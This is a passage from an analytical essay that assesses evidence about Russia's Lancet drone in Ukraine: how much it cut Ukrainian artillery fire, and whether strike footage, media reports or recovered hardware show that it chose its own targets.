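Kaushal and Cranny-Evans argue that the *p*-values, all below 0.002, rule out chance. That claim is too strong if neighbouring weeks resemble each other, as they usually do in weekly data from a war. Two series that drift in opposite directions over several years can produce a low *p*-value without either affecting the other.

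The second test was whether Lancet strikes were followed by less shelling one, two or three weeks later, after allowing for fixed differences between sectors and between months.

| Weeks after the Lancet strikes | Estimated effect on shelling | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.112 | −0.552 to 0.329 |
| 2 | −0.155 | −0.469 to 0.160 |
| 3 | −0.280 | −0.636 to 0.075 |

Both quantities are on a logarithmic scale, so the last estimate means roughly that a 10% increase in Lancet strikes was followed by a fall of just under 3% in shelling events three weeks later. But all three intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans acknowledge that the results are not statistically significant, and suggest that noise in the data may be the reason. Alternatively, the weekly correlations may have come largely from shared trends, which the second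 test partly removes.

They also infer that shelling fell after Lancet use rose, rather than before. The published test doesn't establish this, because it doesn't check whether a fall in shelling predicts more Lancet strikes later. They accept that Russia may have used Lancets to make up for a lack of artillery.

Even a clear result would have shown only that Lancets replaced some shelling, not how many Ukrainian guns they destroyed. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe the Lancet's effect as "modest but discernible", and note that Russia still worked hard to obtain more shells and made heavy use of glide bombs. "Modest" seems fair, but their evidence that the effect is discernible comes more from the battlefield than from the statistics.

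### Evidence from outside the videos

A Ukrainian artillery officer's account supports the May 2024 peak in LostArmour's count. That month, the officer told Reuters that Lancets were arriving one after another, minutes apart, on the Kharkiv front. The officer had also served at Chasiv Yar, another focus of Russian attacks, and had never seen so many. Cranny-Evans's earlier interviews suggest that the frequency of Lancet attacks varied greatly by place. Some Ukrainian commanders encountered Lancets more often than artillery fire, while others rarely saw one.

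Oleksandr, an air defence specialist in Ukraine's 47th Brigade, told the Kyiv Independent in 2023 that a Lancet could make out equipment hidden in bushes and dive on it "like a falcon". Someone in the brigade had once shot one down with a rifle, which he called a complete fluke. Such testimony also has a selection bias, because it excludes crews killed by Lancets.

Changes in how Ukrainian gunners worked are stronger evidence, because they were burdensome. Watling and Reynolds report that in 2023 howitzers usually had to move within 2 to 15 minutes of opening fire. According to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, the Lancet made moving dangerous too, and guns that stayed put needed nets around them. Crews began leaving their guns after firing. By 2024 they kept the guns in "cold" hides between missions and moved them to "hot" hides to fire, ideally with several hot hides to choose from.

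The Lancet can reduce Ukrainian artillery fire without hitting anything, by keeping guns under cover, where they don't fire. The databases don't record this effect. Other drones and artillery also threatened the guns, so the Lancet can't be credited with the whole effect. The Lancet was also only part of the reason Ukraine put up nets over main roads in the Donetsk region. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the regional head, Vadym Filashkin, said the nets were meant to stop small first-person-view attack drones as well as Lancets.

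Official assessments also treated the Lancet as a serious threat. Watling and Reynolds, who showed their study to the Ukrainian military before publication, wrote in September 2023 that protecting guns from Lancets was becoming "a critical priority". On 1 November (the date given in Rubryka's *Russia requalifies reconnaissance drones to strike Ukrainian artillery*), British defence intelligence called the Lancet a "step change" in Russia's use of small drones. In the same text, reproduced by Forces News, it said the Lancet was increasingly prominent in strikes on enemy artillery. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, wrote the same day that Lancets working with reconnaissance drones were "quite difficult" to counter. None of these assessments gives a hit rate, and the people who wrote them had presumably seen many of the same videos.

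Ukrainian opinion in April 2026 was more divided about how far the Lancet deserved its reputation. Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands Ukraine's 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment, told Ukrainska Pravda that everyone knew how much damage Lancets had done. The blogger who writes Potuzhnyi Informator, a Telegram channel analysing drone operations, agreed that they were dangerous but attributed their fame to the footage. The blogger argued that Ukraine's American-made HIMARS rocket launchers had been more effective, but that the Lancet let people watch the strike as it happened.

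## Can the footage show whether a Lancet chose its own target?

In the autumn of 2023, Lancet videos began to show a box that stayed on the target during the dive, with a short message indicating a lock. The box is consistent with three degrees of automation, and viewers can rarely tell from a video of the dive which one was used. Several outlets nevertheless took it as a sign that the Lancet had begun to pick its own targets.

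### Three levels of automation

With target tracking, a person chooses an object and software keeps the drone pointed at it. The software can do this without identifying the object, by storing a patch of the image and finding the same patch in each new frame. Target recognition software labels objects by type, such as tank or howitzer, but the operator may still make every decision. With autonomous target selection, the weapon's software, rather than a person, chooses which object to attack.

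| Level | What the software does | What may appear on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Target tracking | Follows an object that a person chose | A box that moves with the object, a "locked" message, a steady dive |
| Target recognition | Labels objects by type | Boxes around one or more objects, perhaps with type names |
| Autonomous target selection | Decides which object to attack | Any of these, or no markings at all |

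On-screen graphics don't show whether a Lancet chose its own target. A drone under full manual control can display a box just to help the pilot, and a drone that selects its own target needs no graphics because nobody has to read them. The difference is whether somebody gave a command, and the footage can't show that because the nose camera films the ground rather than the crew.

The target has often been chosen before the clip begins. When a reconnaissance drone is overhead, someone watching its video has probably already picked out the gun or radar. An ordinary Lancet strike is therefore more likely to have had a human-chosen target, whatever graphics appear in the footage. This inference is weaker when a Lancet flies without a reconnaissance drone, and a nose-camera clip doesn't show whether one was present.

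Brooks described an unusual clip that shows a crew at work. The pilot, attacking a Ukrainian artillery piece, appeared to steer with a mouse and the W, A, S and D keys. This is decent evidence of manual control in that strike, though software could have taken over for the last few seconds.

Whoever publishes a clip decides where it starts, and can crop it, blur it or add graphics. On-screen graphics are still worth studying. Bellingcat's *Identifying Small Drones from Screenshots and Displays* (2024) explains how a small box reading "7.0x" can help narrow down which version of the DJI Mavic, a common Chinese drone, took a picture. This works because the manufacturer publishes specifications to compare the zoom figure with. No comparable public guide to the Lancet's display seems to exist, so analysts have to guess what its boxes mean.

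A Lancet's nose camera is destroyed on impact, so any published video from it must have reached the crew by radio. Grey Dynamics' *Lancet 3* describes a Lancet that goes "offline" once it has acquired its target, which makes jamming useless against it. If the drone lost all contact at that point, the crew would receive no nose-camera video of its final seconds. Nose-camera footage is therefore least likely to show the strikes in which automation matters most.

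### One clip, three readings

The most discussed clip dates from 18 October 2023 and shows an attack on what appeared to be an RM-70, a Czech-made rocket launcher, near Toretsk, about 9 km from the front. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone*, the operator first kept the object inside a large square frame. A green border then appeared around it with the message "target acquired", and the crosshair stayed on the object until the strike.

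According to that description, a person already had the launcher in the frame before the software did anything visible, which is consistent with target tracking. The message also describes the state of the lock, not the type of object. Recognition software could have been running as well, but it isn't needed to explain what was described.

Other outlets drew bolder conclusions from the same footage. EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia’s Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets* took the green box to suggest that the Lancet could detect and recognise targets independently, but added "if true". Defence Security Asia's *Russian Kamikaze Drone ‘Lancet’ Empowered by AI for Autonomous Targeting* included no such caveat and treated the video as confirmation that the drone worked without any human intervention. The only evidence it offered was the view from the nose camera.

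### Product 53

Some of these expectations came from publicity for a newer version of the drone, Product 53 (Izdeliye-53). Charter 97 (2023) reported that Aeroscan, a Russian commercial drone operator, had presented it that August as able to identify targets by itself using preset parameters. Russian sources then dated its first use in Ukraine to 21 October.

*Russian forces use new drone that autonomously identifies targets* (Ivashkiv, 2023) presented the capability as a fact in its headline and opening sentence, citing the Institute for the Study of War. But the institute's assessment, summarised a few lines later, was only that the drone "reportedly" had an automatic targeting system, and it added that Product 53 was not yet in widespread use. Faragasso's study for the Washington-based Institute for Science and International Security, *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign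 Parts*, noted that no evidence of actual use had emerged.

The dates don't fit well either, because the RM-70 strike came three days before Product 53's reported debut on 21 October. Ordinary Lancets may already have had the locking software, or 21 October may be when the reports appeared rather than when the drone first flew. Either way, the clip is weak evidence about Product 53.

Even taken at face value, "preset parameters" is ambiguous. A person has chosen the target if the crew loads the picture or position of one particular howitzer, but the drone selects it if the crew loads only the category "howitzer" and the drone attacks whichever one it finds. Grey Dynamics reports a similarly ambiguous claim by the manufacturer that Product 54, a longer-range version with a combustion engine, can autonomously engage "predetermined targets".

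### Markings that came and went

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a clip that appeared in late January 2024, in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then diverted at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. This failure is better evidence of automation than most of the successful strikes, because a pilot with a clear view would have had no reason to steer into debris. It suggests that software was guiding the final approach and lost track of the vehicle, but it doesn't show whether a person or the software had chosen that target.

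On 14 February, Hambling wrote in Forbes that Lancet videos from roughly the previous two weeks no longer had the box or the words "target locked". Hambling concluded that Russia had released automated target recognition software too early and withdrawn it. LostArmour was then adding about 160 strikes a month, or around 75 in two weeks. If the markings had been common before, chance alone probably doesn't explain their absence, although some of those videos would have shown only the reconnaissance drone's view.

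But the absence of the box from a video doesn't prove that the drone lacked the software. Crews could have turned off the display and kept the function, or publishers could have started hiding the graphics once foreign analysts were writing about them. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't*, published on 20 February 2024, pointed out that video alone can't show whether the software was guiding the drone or only highlighting the target for its operator. It also stated that the moving box would require some form of object recognition, but a tracker can follow a patch of pixels without recognising anything.

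Three specialists told Breaking Defense they found Hambling's interpretation plausible or probable. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at the American research organisation CNA, thought it was accurate and said such technology needs a lot of testing. Bendett had spoken to Hambling for the original article, so his opinion is not fully independent. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security had written earlier that month that the Lancet's advertised autonomy was "unverified", and told Breaking Defense that Russian industry often makes "pretty outlandish claims". Alexander Kott, former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, had seen no independent confirmation of Hambling's account and added, "I don't think one can even exist."

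About two weeks later, on 1 March, Forbes published another article by Hambling, headlined "Russian Kamikaze Drone Now Seems to Identify Its Own Targets". The headline describes recognizing a target, which is still different from deciding to attack it.

Kaushal and Cranny-Evans wrote in a 2026 RUSI study that Russia had begun to use "automated terminal guidance" around the end of 2023. They cite only that Forbes article for this, so their study doesn't independently confirm it. Their wording also claims less than the headline, since terminal guidance can mean only tracking an object that the operator has picked.

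The Institute for the Study of War assessed in June 2025 that drones with this kind of machine vision could not independently distinguish targets and still relied on people. It also noted that the footage showed Lancets hitting some guns and rocket launchers but not targeting camouflaged ones.

### What the databases record

Neither Oryx's list nor the published summaries of LostArmour's data record how a drone was guided.

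The Open Source Munitions Portal (OSMP, 2026) has a "Guidance" field, but its entries describe munitions seen in photographs, not strikes. A guidance label there would indicate how that type of weapon can be guided, rather than what happened in a particular attack. For a Lancet image from January 2026, the analyst could not confirm even the exact model.

OECD's *Russian AI-Enabled Lancet Drone Causes Destruction in Ukraine Conflict* (2023), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, gives a less cautious account, classing the Lancet-3 as a system that recognises and autonomously attacks targets. The entry is dated 30 May 2023, almost five months before the RM-70 clip. An AI system wrote the summary, and the page carries a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view.

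Without a record of guidance mode, the strike data can't support claims about autonomy. In January 2025 Army Recognition set LostArmour's 77.7% hit share beside the claim that the Lancet can "operate without continuous human input once launched". It gave no source for that claim. A reader could easily conclude that the percentage measures how well the drone performs by itself, when the figure lumps together every published strike, however the crew guided it. To test the claim, someone would have to sort the strikes into manual and automated ones and compare the results. (The claim is also weaker than it sounds, because a drone that tracks a target chosen by its operator doesn't need continuous input either.)

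*Constraint Breeds Lethality Three Models of Military AI Adoption*, an article from the US Army War College's press, uses Lancet strike data in an argument about how armies buy AI. It gives a total of roughly 2,800 strikes "through mid-2024", a figure LostArmour's count didn't reach until about half a year later. The total doesn't show how many of the strikes involved AI.

### Evidence from recovered drones

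Wreckage is firmer evidence of what the Lancet could do. By March 2023 Ukrainians had taken apart a captured one and found a Jetson TX2, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia that can run image-recognition software. Faragasso's summary of findings states that this module enables the drone to seek and track objects autonomously. The body of the same study says only that Russian designers can program such a module to help identify potential targets and relay the information to an operator.

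The module was in the drone about seven months before the lock markings drew attention in October 2023, so its presence doesn't show when Russia added a given function or whether a crew used it.

Ukrainian military intelligence has tended to word this kind of inference cautiously. When it found a Jetson in a new Russian cruise missile, it wrote that the part "may indicate" the use of AI, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). In March 2026, it reported that an operator guides the Lancet in real time and that Russia is trying to add elements of autonomous targeting, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026). NACP (2024), a Ukrainian government agency, also described the Lancet as attacking after a command from its operator.

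By contrast, Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that another Russian drone, the V2U, selects its own targets. The V2U also carries a Jetson, though of a newer generation than the Lancet's, so similar hardware can evidently support quite different degrees of automation.

On 16 March 2026, pieces of a Lancet fell near the Independence Monument in central Kyiv, more than 200 km from the Russian border. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express suggested in a preliminary analysis, relayed by Kyiv Post, that the drone used AI to fly in a swarm and strike without contact with an operator. It also pointed to coloured circles on the drone's body, like those on V2Us. A retired Ukrainian major, Oleksii Hetman, also described such drones as working without outside control, according to TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv*.

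Militarnyi's *Russia Attacks Kyiv With Unidentified Drone With X-Shaped Wings* reports that the circles are believed to help drones stay in formation. Ukrainska Pravda was probably referring to the same circles when it mentioned "AI tags" in a photo caption the following month. If so, the tags are markings for other drones' cameras, used for flying together rather than for choosing targets.

Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, at first doubted that a Lancet could have flown so far and suggested that Shahed drones had dropped the debris. According to Sereda's *How the wreckage of the 'Lancet' ended up on Maidan*, he later said that the Russians had removed the warheads from 40 Lancets, fitted extra batteries and waited for a favourable wind so that the wreckage would be seen in Kyiv. He said operators could still control the drones at an altitude of 1.5 km but could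 not use them against targets on the ground. If this account is right, the most publicised "AI Lancet" was not choosing a target.

The recovered drones contained a laser distance sensor, a camera, and extra memory and processing power, as Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's sanctions adviser, said in Hromadske's *Lancet drones that attacked Kyiv contain components from Western countries*. These parts would be useful for autonomous targeting, but also for navigation or for tracking a target that a person had picked.

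### What would settle it

Kott's view that independent confirmation can't exist seems too pessimistic. Ukraine has recovered Lancets with their electronics, and an intact memory chip might hold the targeting software. If it does, analysts could check whether the drone can recognise types of object and whether it will attack before an operator confirms the target. The findings published so far list the drone's parts but include none of its code.

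A Lancet's software would still show only what the drone can do. The best evidence about a particular strike would be a flight log recording when the operator marked an object, when the lock began and whether the radio link was working. Intercepted signals could partly replace a log. Kyiv Post reported that Ukrainian investigators were collecting radio and radar data after the Kyiv attack. Commands arriving throughout a dive would point to a human pilot. A lack of commands would be harder to interpret, because a drone tracking a target its operator chose may not need any more.

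Testimony from Lancet crews, or their training manuals, could explain what the box means and who places it. The value of testimony would depend on the witness. *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, by craigssmith, reports a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy that Ukrainian drones searched for and attacked targets without human supervision. Kokhanovskyy is an entrepreneur with a drone start-up, so he has a commercial reason to make the claim. A captured Lancet operator would have different motives, but interviewers could ask how the operator starts an attack.
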